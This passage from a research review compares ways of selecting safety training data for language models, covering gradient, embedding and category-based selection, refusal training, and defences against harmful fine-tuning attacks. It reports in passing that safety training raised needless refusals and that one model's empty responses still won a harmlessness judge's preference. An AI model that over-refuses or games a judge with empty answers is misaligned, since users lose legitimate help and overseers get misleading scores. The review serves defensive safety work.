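*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) reduces the extra compute to about 5.6% by using a linear formula to predict each document's gradient-based score from a fixed embedding. The formula is fitted to true scores from ordinary training steps, so it follows the model as it changes. This approach has two likely problems for safety data. A linear formula tends to give similar scores to a harmless and a dangerous request if their embeddings are nearly the same. The formula is also fitted only to items that the model trains on, so if it gives all requests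 about weapons a low score, the data needed to correct it may never be collected. Reserving some places in the training data for random items from each harm category would help.

### What a fixed measure misses

A fixed representation can't show that the model has forgotten something. In Bach and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 3.2% before the four rounds of harmless fine-tuning and an average of 44.2% during ordinary fine-tuning. The category counts and prompt embeddings of the model's original safety data would have been the same before and after.

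A coverage rule can skip the data a retrained model needs most. Suppose 40 prompts about weapons lie close to five that people labelled in the first round. After further training, the model answers 12 of the 40. The rule still counts all 40 as covered, so it selects none of them.

Changing the selection over time only partly solves this. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes the features once but chooses a new subset for every epoch. The method favours items with common features at first and items with rare features later. It also subtracts a penalty of $\lambda\log(1+u)$ from each item's score, where $u$ is the number of times the item has been selected. If $\lambda$ is half the largest possible difference between two scores, an item selected seven times always ranks below one never selected.

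Zhou and colleagues report that their method matched the accuracy of training on all the data and was more than twice as fast. They tested it on four image datasets and one text classification dataset, but not on training a language model to refuse harmful requests. Rotation would cover rare harms at some point, but the timing would depend on a schedule, and the model might forget a harm just after it was covered.

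We think it's better to combine a fixed representation with new test results. The developer can test the model on prompts from each harm category after every round and stop counting a prompt as covered if the model now fails on it. In the example, this would make the 12 weapons prompts available for selection again and require sampling and judging only 40 responses.

Restoring lost behaviour may also take less data than teaching it did. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models that had lost their alignment through later fine-tuning relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

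## Evidence from reasoning and instruction tuning

The most careful comparisons of representations use maths problems, language inference and general instructions instead of safety data. Some of these studies test whether a dataset that is diverse in a given representation trains a better model. Others test closeness to a target task rather than diversity.

### Predicting performance from diversity

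The first attempts compared whole datasets. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, fine-tuned Llama 7B on nine public instruction datasets and measured the diversity of each by its *log-determinant distance*:

$$\text{LDD} = \frac{1}{N}\log\frac{\det R}{\det L}$$

Here $L$ holds the similarities among a dataset's $N$ items, and $R$ those among $N$ random points on a sphere, which are about as diverse as points can be. A smaller distance between the two means a more diverse dataset. With gradients as the representation, the distance had a correlation of −0.85 with how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Neither a sentence encoder's embeddings nor Llama's hidden states gave a useful prediction.

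That's a strong correlation, but with nine datasets its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The datasets also came from different sources, so the diverse ones may have had better or longer responses. Selecting for length alone had a large effect when Wang and colleagues chose 10,000 of the 50,000 items in Alpaca, an instruction dataset. The model won 18% of comparisons after random selection, 26% after selection for gradient diversity and 39% after selection of the longest responses. On UltraChat, a more diverse dataset, it won 58% after selection for gradient diversity and 57% after random selection.

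In the Alpaca experiment, selecting for diversity in unnormalized gradients lowered the win rate to 8% and cut the average length of the model's answers from 90 tokens to 34. This fits the tendency of selection on unnormalized gradients to favour short responses.

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) removed the differences in source by having one language model write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million language inference items, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained a small model on each of 300 subsets of this data and compared only subsets of the same size.

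Random subsets of one pool all have nearly the same diversity, so Jung and colleagues had to construct subsets that varied in it. They built some by sampling evenly across clusters, some by repeatedly adding items similar to those already chosen, and others by mixing subsets. They used both gradients and embeddings to build them, so that diversity varied in both representations. They then trained a model on each subset and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks that differ from the training data, relative to a model trained on the whole pool.

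G-Vendi is the Vendi Score of normalized gradients from a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy model, used without further training. The fairest comparison is with the Vendi Score of sentence embeddings, because only the representation changes. The embeddings came from an encoder 14 times larger than the proxy. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with performance. In the last column, we convert the maths correlations into the chance that the better-performing of two random subsets also scores higher on the measure, assuming that the measure and performance follow a joint normal distribution.

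| Diversity measure | Maths | Language inference | Picks the better maths subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Entropy of skill labels | 0.81 | not tested | 81% |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 | 77% |

Gradients did best on both tasks, but their lead over embeddings was much smaller in language inference than in maths. The 300 subsets cover five combinations of task and size, and with only about 60 subsets for each, the gap in maths is probably real, but the gap in language inference could easily be due to chance.

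The deliberately wide range of diversity also raises the correlations. A developer usually chooses between selections that are all fairly diverse. If diversity varied half as much and everything else stayed the same, a linear correlation of 0.90 would fall to about 0.72.

Diversity mattered most on tests unlike the training data. On the seven benchmarks of this kind, training on a diverse set of 10,000 items often gave better results than training on a less diverse set of 100,000. The size of the set mattered more on tests similar to the training data.

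The choice of proxy made some difference. On subsets of 10,000 maths items, the correlation was 0.90 with the original proxy and 0.91 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.77 with a version of the original proxy without instruction tuning. Jung and colleagues also trained three models on five of the subsets, and the more diverse subsets gave better results for all three.

### Varied reasoning against varied personas

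Jung and colleagues then built two datasets to find out what gradients measure that embeddings don't. They had a language model write maths problems from example problems and a persona (a short description of a person). One dataset used many example problems and few personas, so the reasoning varied more than the settings. The other used few example problems and many personas.

| | Varied reasoning | Varied personas |
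| --- | --- | --- |
| Example problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Performance, 10,000 items | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi, 10,000 items | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings, 10,000 items | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Performance, 50,000 items | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi, 50,000 items | 104 | 88 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings, 50,000 items | 30.8 | 31.2 |

The dataset with varied reasoning produced much better models. G-Vendi ranked it first at both 10,000 and 50,000 items, while the embedding score ranked the other dataset first. At 50,000 items, however, the embedding scores differ by less than their standard deviation across repeat runs, so the misranking is only convincing at 10,000.

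The team designed these datasets to separate topic from reasoning. The result shows that embeddings can rank datasets in the wrong order, but not how often this happens with ordinary data, where diversity measured with embeddings still had a correlation of 0.75 with performance.

*Prismatic Synthesis* also uses gradients to generate data. It clusters the existing items by gradient, has a language model write new ones, keeps those that fall in the half of the clusters with the fewest items, and repeats. Jung and colleagues used it to generate a million maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 75.3% on seven hard benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for a model of the same size whose training data came from a far larger generator.

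Performance levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 items with ordinary generation or generation from personas. Jung and colleagues didn't run the same procedure with clusters of embeddings, so the results support seeking out sparse regions but don't show that those regions have to be identified in gradient space.

### One representation, eleven measures

Even with a fixed representation, the way a developer turns similarities into a score can change which datasets look diverse. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 existing diversity measures on 53 datasets of 10,000 items each. They drew most of the datasets from the same pool of 396,000 conversations, using selection rules such as k-center, k-means and facility location. They represented every item by the average last-layer hidden state of the model they were about to train.

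GPT-4 judged the trained models on two instruction-following benchmarks. The table shows how strongly seven of the measures and NovelSum, the team's own measure, correlate with the combined score. Each figure is the average of a linear and a rank correlation. The Qwen results come from 25 datasets.

| Diversity measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word variety (type-token ratio) | −0.27 | −0.30 |
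| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Entropy across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Log-determinant distance | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vendi Score, order 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Spread within clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Facility location works well on Llama but barely works on Qwen, so a developer can't assume that a measure that works on one model will work on another. The Llama figures also partly reflect an easy test. For 24 of the Llama datasets, Yang and colleagues took between one and 5,000 distinct items and repeated them until they had 10,000. Any measure that detects gross repetition does well on these datasets, although most developers would remove the copies first. Differences between realistic selection rules were smaller. On Llama, the combined score was 1.32 for k-means, 1.31 for k-center and 1.20 for random selection,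 compared with −1.35 for the duplicated set with 100 distinct items.

NovelSum adds up the distances between items but gives more weight to close neighbours and crowded regions:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(j)}\,\sigma_j^{0.5}\,d(i,j)$$

The rank is 1 for the item nearest to $i$, 2 for the next, and so on. The density $\sigma_j$ is the inverse of the average distance from item $j$ to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. Yang and colleagues reason that small differences matter more in crowded subjects such as maths and code. Selecting data to maximise NovelSum gave Llama a score of 1.55, the best score from any rule they tried.

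Its correlation depends heavily on the exponents. On Llama, it fell from 0.97 to 0.76 when they raised the exponent on density from 0.5 to 1, and to 0.55 when they removed the weighting by rank. They tried these settings on the same datasets that gave the 0.97, so the 0.90 on Qwen is probably a fairer estimate of how well the measure works.

In safety data, the density factor could help by stretching the distance between a harmless and a dangerous phishing question if many similar questions surround them. But it could also hurt by favouring detail in common subjects. If the ten nearest neighbours of a fraud prompt are 0.1 away on average, and those of an isolated weapons prompt are 0.4 away, the same distance counts twice as much when measured to the fraud prompt as when measured to the weapons prompt.

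Yang and colleagues also removed every item shorter than 256 tokens, because short items were often low-quality and unusual. The same filter would discard most stock refusals from safety data.

### Closeness to a target

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of representations under a fixed selection rule. It tests how well each representation finds training items similar to examples of a target task. A representation that does this well may still be poor at telling those items apart.

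Nayak and colleagues selected data from Tulu 2, an instruction dataset, by greedy round-robin, in which each target example in turn takes the most similar item left in the pool until the budget runs out. They applied this rule to LESS gradients, averaged hidden states and sentence embeddings, using cosine similarity for all three. The model was Llama 2 7B, and the five target tasks covered general reasoning, coding, maths, questions in several languages and professional knowledge.

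In the first experiment, they ranked the pool by closeness to the target, divided it into ten bands and trained on 500 items from each. If a representation is informative, the closest band should give the lowest loss on the target examples and the farthest band the highest. Only gradients showed this pattern consistently. With hidden states, the farthest band gave the lowest loss on the general reasoning task, and with embeddings it did so on the professional knowledge task.

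Lower loss didn't always mean better answers. In the closest band, embeddings beat gradients on four of the five tasks, even though gradients left the model with a much lower loss on the target examples every time.

The second experiment varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 items and averaged results over three training runs. Gradients did best on three tasks and hidden states did best on maths, while random selection was competitive on coding. Random selection was usually weaker at small budgets but often matched popular methods at larger ones. When the pool was Dolci Instruct instead, embeddings and hidden states matched or beat gradients on the target tasks. The ranking of representations therefore depends on what the pool contains, and none of these pools resembles a collection of dangerous requests and refusals.

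Nayak and colleagues also held the gradients fixed and changed the selection rule. LESS's original rule, which scores each item by its highest similarity to any target example, did consistently worse on three of the five tasks. They suggest that it favours items close to only some of the target examples, which would be a serious fault for rare harms. Round-robin avoids this by giving each target example the same number of turns. If five of 500 target examples concern weapons and 1,000 items are selected, each example gets two turns, so ten items are chosen for the weapons examples.

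### Hidden states, gradients and a rare label

Du and colleagues' overlap figures suggested that representation matters more than the selection rule. They also measured performance by training more than 1,200 models on hate-speech classification, commonsense reasoning and dialogue summarization, using between 5% and 70% of the data. Methods based on hidden states did no better than random selection on any task, and fine-tuning the model before reading its hidden states made little difference. Gradient methods were competitive on most tasks, but no selection rule was best everywhere.

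They offer a reason why gradients might be more useful. In the last layer of a classifier with two labels, the gradient of item $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{y_i h_i}{1 + e^{z_i}}$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state, $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1), and $z_i$ measures how far the item lies on the correct side of the boundary between the labels. The label sets the sign, and the denominator shrinks the gradients of easy items, just as the DPO weight does for learned pairs. The same difference between hidden states therefore counts for less among the easy items.

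This can't fully explain G-Vendi's success, because scaling every gradient to length 1 cancels the denominator. Only the direction of the hidden state and the sign of the label would remain in the last layer. G-Vendi's advantage may instead come from the other layers and the many tokens of each response, which this two-label analysis leaves out.

The experiment closest to safety used the hate-speech dataset, where 10% of items are hateful. LESS selected very few hateful items until the budget reached 90% of the data. Items with the same label tend to have similar gradients, so a rule that selects items close to mostly harmless validation data keeps selecting harmless ones. LESS performed well only when Du and colleagues made the selection keep the original ratio of labels.

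This is direct evidence that a good gradient representation can still leave out a minority class. It also supports using labels and gradients together, as a quota does. But keeping the original ratio wouldn't be enough for a rare, severe harm, because the selected data would contain no more examples of it than an average random draw.

### What might transfer to safety

Skill labels are the nearest equivalent of harm categories in these studies, and they predicted maths performance better than embeddings did. Jung and colleagues used a list of skills that GPT-4 had extracted from two maths datasets, and had a language model assign every relevant skill to each problem. The result suggests that a written list can capture useful diversity. However, the same two datasets supplied the examples for generating the pool, which gave the list an advantage, and a list of harms may fit new requests less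 well.

Skills also describe what the model has to do, while harm categories describe what the request is about. A closer equivalent in safety would be labels for what a good response has to do, such as refuse, answer without operational details, or recognise a disguised request. A developer could use these labels alongside harm categories, though no study here tests them on safety data.

The strongest argument that these findings transfer to safety data is that diversity helped most on tests unlike the training data, and safety training has to work on requests nobody has written yet, including new jailbreaks. But Jung and colleagues warn that their correlation appears only when data quality is carefully controlled, so G-Vendi can't rank two datasets from unrelated sources. The warning is relevant to safety data because many safety pools combine sources with different annotators and policies.

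Safety data also differs from maths data in its responses. Each maths problem has its own solution, whereas requests about different harms have similar gradients when they receive the same stock refusal. A safety dataset with one stock refusal would therefore resemble the dataset with varied personas, and G-Vendi would probably give it a low score even if it covered many harms.

Evidence on preference pairs is limited. Wang and colleagues computed gradients for four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, using the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. By their measure, these datasets were more diverse overall than the instruction datasets. They didn't train models on the pairs, so it is unclear whether the extra diversity makes a model safer or only reflects differences in wording between responses.

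A larger obstacle is that all these studies evaluate a selection by its average performance. Suppose one selection raises the rate of safe responses by 2 points in 13 harm categories and lowers it by 20 points in the weapons category. The average over the 14 categories still rises by 0.4 points, so a measure that predicted the average perfectly would give this selection a higher score.

The same loss can be hard to see in G-Vendi, because G-Vendi gives rare groups as little weight as plain entropy does. Suppose 1,000 items fall into 100 groups, with identical gradients within each group and perpendicular gradients between groups. Five items concern weapons, and the rest are split evenly among the other 99 groups. The G-Vendi score is 99.8. Replacing the five weapons items with items from the other groups lowers the score only to 99.0, even though the selection no longer covers weapons at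 all. In the persona experiment, G-Vendi varied by about 1 between repeat runs on the same kind of data, so a developer would probably dismiss a drop of 0.8 as noise.

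## Evidence from safety training

A representation that predicts accuracy in maths may not help select data that makes a model safer. Several studies test this more directly by selecting safety data in different ways, training a model on each selection, and measuring how often the model gives harmful answers.

### Categories, embeddings and random draws

*How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing representations. It is the published version of *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, the test of category quotas described earlier. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. Each example in the pool pairs an instruction based on Anthropic's red-team conversations with a safe response generated by a language model.

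They chose the safety examples in four ways:

1. Draw at random from the whole pool.
2. Have a language model label the harm categories, then draw equally from each category at random.
3. Use the same labels, but average the sentence embeddings in each category and take the examples closest to the average.
4. Do without the language model's labels. Compare each example's embedding with those of BeaverTails items that have a single category label, assign the example to the most similar category, and take the highest scorers in each.

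They also ran the last three methods on refusals of harmful requests only. The harm score in the table is an average over 700 BeaverTails test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4. The attack success rate comes from SALAD-Bench. Lower is better for both.

| Safety examples | Harm, 100 | Harm, 150 | Harm, 500 | Attacks, 100 | Attacks, 150 | Attacks, 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.64 | 38.7% | 27.4% | 8.7% |
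| Equal categories | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 37.1% | 23.4% | 8.4% |
| Closest to category average | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 28.6% | 23.9% | 9.6% |
| Closest to BeaverTails items | 1.91 | 1.29 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 22.6% | 10.0% |
| Equal categories, refusals only | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 31.4% | 20.4% | 7.8% |
| Closest to category average, refusals only | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 27.3% | 21.2% | 8.4% |
| Closest to BeaverTails items, refusals only | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.69 | 24.8% | 26.3% | 9.2% |

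With 150 examples, all the structured methods beat random selection. With 500, balancing the categories made no difference to the harm score, and the two embedding methods without the refusal filter did slightly worse than random. Some convergence between methods is inevitable as samples grow, because their selections overlap more. A sample of 500 is a fifth of the pool, and two random samples of 1,000 would share about 400 examples.

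Across the seven budgets that Pham and colleagues tried, balancing the categories lowered the harm score by an average of 0.05. The effect is small but fairly consistent, as the balanced selection never had a higher harm score than the random one. Taking the examples closest to each category's average helped at the three smallest budgets, but not at the four larger ones. We would expect this if the model learns the main lesson from a few typical examples and further ones are mostly redundant.

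The results for the embedding methods are less certain. The team averaged random selection over ten trials, but it reports a single figure without a confidence interval for each embedding method because those methods always select the same examples. Training on fixed examples still involves chance, though. In the last row, the harm score rose from 1.39 to 1.44 when the budget grew from 100 to 150, even though the larger set should contain the smaller one. Random selection improved by 0.36 over the same range. We therefore wouldn't draw any conclusion from the difference of 0.03 between equal categories and similarity to BeaverTails items at 150 examples.

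The harm score may also favour the structured methods. The language model labelled the pool with BeaverTails' categories, and the fourth method took its reference items from BeaverTails too. The team therefore balanced the training data over the same list of harms that organises the test. On SALAD-Bench, a more independent check, equal categories beat random selection at six of the seven budgets.

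The study doesn't test diversity in embedding space. Both embedding methods spread the budget over categories and then select the most typical items within each, which is almost the opposite of k-center selection. Because they also change the selection rule, comparing them with equal categories doesn't isolate the effect of the representation. The test prompts have category labels, but the study reports no results by category.

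(The abstract claims a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data. That reduction matches the score of 1.39 with 100 examples, compared with 2.37 without safety data, and 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000.)

### Refusals as training examples

The refusal filter came from a separate experiment. Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the pool by whether each instruction was harmful and whether the response refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm more than safe answers to them, needless refusals, or ordinary helpful answers did.

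Restricting the data to refusals seems to matter at least as much as balancing its categories. Balancing lowered the harm score by 0.05 on average, and restricting the balanced selection to refusals lowered it by another 0.08. On SALAD-Bench, balancing lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 points on average, and the restriction to refusals lowered it by 2.0. This fits the finding that refusals of different harms have similar gradients, since a model might learn much the same thing from any of them.

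*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* also compares balanced refusals with random examples on four other models, at budgets of 50 and 100. The balanced refusals did better in all eight comparisons. For example, they lowered Mistral's harm score from 1.21 to 1.01 with 50 examples. But the tables don't include random draws from the refusals alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selecting only refusals from the effect of balancing them.

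Neither safety test penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. The team measured these refusals separately with XSTest and found that they rose as the team added more safety examples, while the safety gains shrank.

### Matching safety data to fine-tuning data

SPARD is for a provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues took a set of maths problems and added one harmful example for every ten problems. They then chose safety examples equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data.

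They measure a safety example's relevance by its highest similarity to any item in the fine-tuning data:

$$q_i = \max_{z \in D_{\text{ft}}} \cos(\phi_i, \phi_z)$$

The vectors are SPARD's averaged hidden states, which the team computes with the model it is about to fine-tune.

Attacks succeeded 68.8% of the time with the least similar safety examples and 11.4% with moderately to highly similar ones. When the average similarity reached about 0.94, the rate rose to 16.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this rise to redundancy, because highly similar examples cover only a small range of harms. Their explanation is plausible, but a 5-point rise on one curve could also be due to chance.

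"Relevant" here may mean relevant to the attack rather than to maths. The fine-tuning data include the harmful examples, and the pool of safe responses comes from the same sources as the attacks, so a safe response to a harmful question is probably closest to one of the harmful examples. In the team's plot of the data, the most relevant safety examples cluster around the attack. The result therefore mainly supports giving safe answers to the kinds of questions in the attack, and doesn't show that safety examples about maths protect a maths model.

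SPARD combines relevance and diversity in the same kind of kernel as the severity weights, with $q_i^\beta$ as the item score and $\beta = 4$. Each selected item therefore multiplies the determinant by $q_i^8$. Raising an item's relevance from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies its contribution by 1.54. Lowering its similarity to a single selected item from 0.95 to 0.90 multiplies the contribution by 1.95, because $1 - s^2$ rises from 0.0975 to 0.19. In this range, neither relevance nor diversity dominates. The defence was weaker when $\beta$ was very small, which leaves mostly diversity, or very large, which leaves mostly relevance.

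The method also changes the training. After each update on the fine-tuning data, it computes the loss on a safety example. If the loss is above a threshold $\tau$, it takes an extra step against the gradient $g$ of that loss. A step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss by about $\alpha\|g\|^2$, so the step that just reaches the threshold has size

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} - \tau}{\|g\|^2}$$

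The method caps $\alpha$ at the learning rate of 0.00005. If the loss is 0.3 above the threshold, the cap applies unless $\|g\|^2$ is more than 6,000, so we suspect the correction is often just an ordinary training step on a safety example.

The table shows average attack success rates over four attacks on Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuning without any safety examples gave 87.9%.

| Safety examples | Without the constraint, % | With the constraint, % |
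| --- | --- | --- |
| Least similar to the fine-tuning data | 82.1 | 58.8 |
| Random | 73.6 | 15.9 |
| Most similar to the fine-tuning data | 74.6 | 16.5 |
| Similar and diverse (SPARD) | 74.9 | 9.5 |

Without the constraint, SPARD's selection was no better than the random selection in SafeInstr, a baseline that mixes in the same share of safety examples. With the constraint, SPARD beat random selection by 6.4 points and did better on each of the four attacks. This is likely because ordinary mixing makes safety examples only 3% of the data, against the attack's 10%, while the constraint checks a safety example after every update. The first experiment's rate of 11.4% probably depended on the constraint too, since no selection in these comparisons got the rate for the same attack below 65% without it.

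Choosing the most similar examples did slightly worse than random selection, so relevance alone can't explain SPARD's lead. This is fairly good evidence for adding diversity to relevance in hidden-state space. The evidence would be stronger with error bars and a test of the same rule in another representation.

*Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the finding that safety data least similar to the customer's data works badly. Its method selects safety data before the customer's fine-tuning begins, by learning a weight for each example. It simulates one training step on the weighted examples and then one on harmful data, and adjusts the weights to lower the resulting loss on held-out safety examples. This favours examples whose effect persists after the harmful step. The selected data gave a harmful score 3.5 points lower on average than random data, and 15.1 points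 lower than data chosen to be as different as possible from the customer's. The method never measures how different the selected examples are from each other, so its success isn't evidence that diversity helps.

### Training on a single kind of harm

If learning to refuse one harm taught a model to refuse all the others, covering every category would matter much less. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this on Mistral 7B. They trained it to follow instructions without safety training, then fine-tuned copies on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. Depending on the copy, the safety examples covered many harms, only harassment, or only illegal activities.

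The team produced the safe responses by having a language model criticise and revise harmful answers according to a written constitution. They ran every experiment with each of four constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one on the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 240 prompts from the HarmBench test, averaged over the four constitutions.

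| Test category | Prompts | Before, % | Many harms, % | Harassment only, % | Illegal activities only, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 98 | 10 | 39 | 9 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 89 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 91 | 9 | 27 | 20 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 93 | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Harassment | 21 | 86 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Other harmful requests | 18 | 96 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
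| All | 240 | 92 | 9 | 25 | 13 |

Training only on harassment reduced harmful answers in every category. On chemical and biological prompts, it achieved about two-thirds of the reduction that training on many harms did, but left 39% of answers harmful instead of 10%. The rates for individual constitutions ranged from 31.9% to 44.3% after training only on harassment, compared with 7.6% to 13.8% after training on many harms.

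Leaked training examples can't explain the transfer to chemical and biological prompts. Two language models checked 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the team removed. The same kind of check found no misinformation among the candidate prompts about illegal activities. Training on those prompts still cut harmful answers about misinformation from 91% to 20%, though training on prompts about many kinds of harm cut them to 9%.

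Training on illegal activities worked as well for chemical and biological prompts as training on many harms. This suggests that coverage matters less, provided that the selected categories include a closely related one. However, Del Pinal and colleagues screened the illegal prompts only for misinformation, so some may have concerned drugs or weapons. The test category is also broad. One of their published examples is a question about where to buy party drugs, so a rate for the whole category doesn't show how the model handles requests about nerve agents.

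A developer could use these results to test representations. If distance in a representation reflects how safety transfers, prompts about illegal activities should be closer to the chemical and biological prompts than harassment prompts are. The developer could compute the distances between these groups using sentence embeddings, hidden states and gradients, and compare each set of distances with the table. This check would take little effort, but it would be rough because there are only two narrow training sets. Training on more single categories would make it more informative.

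The table also contains a real example of an average that obscures a weak category. After training only on harassment, the rate of harmful answers was 25% overall but 39% for chemical and biological prompts. The partial transfer agrees with the two-category experiment in *TRIDENT*.

We put less weight on the differences between the constitutions. The significance tests treated the five answers sampled for each prompt as independent. With 42 prompts and a rate near 39%, the standard error could be as large as 7.5 points if the answers to the same prompt always agree. That is too small to explain the gap between 39% and 10%, but large enough to explain much of the range between constitutions. HarmBench also has no harmless requests, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models learned to refuse too much.

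### Random pairs in online DPO

All the studies so far in this section use supervised fine-tuning. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) looks at online DPO, where the model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels selected pairs, and the model trains on them before writing more. The study compares random selection of pairs with an active selection rule, using the same number of labels for each. The rule picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, measured by entropy, and then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

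For harmlessness, the researchers used three small models and 10,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They repeated the comparison with four judges. The table shows how often the judge preferred a model's responses after DPO to its responses before DPO, averaged over three seeds.

| Judge | Llama 3.2 3B, random | Llama 3.2 3B, active | Qwen3 1.7B, random | Qwen3 1.7B, active | Gemma 2B, random | Gemma 2B, active |
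| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver | 86.3% | 87.5% | 60.2% | 60.5% | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 78.9% | 97.4% |
| Skywork | 77.1% | 72.7% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

The active rule and random selection each won six of the 12 comparisons. The active rule's three large wins came in settings where the results of random selection varied greatly between seeds. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random selection won on all three models. The active rule took 181 seconds per round, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection.

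One possible reason for the weak results is that the rule selects pairs with large reward gaps. A large gap means that the model already strongly favours one response. If the judge prefers the same response, the DPO weight is small and the model learns little from the pair. This is our explanation, and the study doesn't test it.

The win rates are also a poor measure of safety. In one run with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the win rate was above 70% even though all 16 responses sampled late in training were empty. An empty response is harmless but useless to someone who asks an ordinary question. The active rule did prevent some of the worst losses of general ability. With the same model and judge, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points after random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and stayed the same after active selection.

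*Random Is Hard to Beat* shows that random selection can be a strong baseline when the candidates come from the current model. This doesn't mean that diverse selection fails, because the active rule uses no representation of the items and doesn't penalise repeats, and the paper lists diversity-based methods among those it didn't test. If a rare harm is missing from the prompts, no rule for choosing between responses would add it.

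### Comparing the designs

None of the studies in the table below applies the same diversity rule to two representations of safety data. The experiment that ran LARF on different layers comes closest to changing only the representation. It shows that the representation can affect safety when the rest of the method stays the same, but LARF isn't designed to increase diversity.

The table lists the main studies that changed the training data and then measured some aspect of safety. Its last column refers to their headline results. The table omits Cat-DPO because it changes the training loss, not the data.

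| Study | Representation | Rule | Model size | Safety measure | Rare or severe harms reported separately? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAR-1 | Harm category and source | Balance the items with top quality scores | 1.5B to 32B | Safe responses on four benchmarks | No |
| TRIDENT | Harm category | Generate requests in 14 categories | 8B | Attack success on seven test sets | Categories compared in one test, but not severity |
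| Del Pinal and colleagues | Harm category | Train on one category or many | 7B | Harmful responses on HarmBench | By category, but not by severity |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | Matched pairs of requests | Add harmless counterparts | 8B | Refusals of political requests | No, one topic only |
| Pham and colleagues | Harm category or sentence embedding | Balance categories, with random or typical items | 7B | Harm score and attack success | No |
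| SPARD | Average last-layer hidden state | Log-determinant weighted by relevance | 3B and 7B | Attack success after harmful fine-tuning | No |
| LARF | Hidden state at one layer | Rank by closeness to harmful examples | 8B | Attack success after fine-tuning | No |
| DOG-DPO | Preference direction | Greedy log-determinant | 1B to 8B | Attack success on four benchmarks | No |
| *Less is Enough* | SAE features | Generate texts for missing features | 7B and 8B | Toxicity detection and reward model accuracy | No |
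| SAFE-DRIFT | Gradient | Match an update with limited side effects | 7B | Truthfulness, stereotypes and bias | No test of dangerous requests |
| *Follow the Gradient* | Gradient | Remove items closest to unsafe responses | 1B to 1.7B | Success of an optimised attack | No |
| DualSelect | Gradient and loss | Choose safety items that conflict with the task | 8B | Judge's preference and attack success | No |
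| Bach and colleagues | Gradient norm | Keep task items near the median | 4B to 8B | Attack success on AdvBench | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned weight for each item | Keep the highest-ranked items | Several models | Harmful score after harmful fine-tuning | No |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | None (uncertainty and reward gap) | Choose uncertain prompts and large gaps | 1.7B to 3B | Judge's preference on harmlessness data | No |
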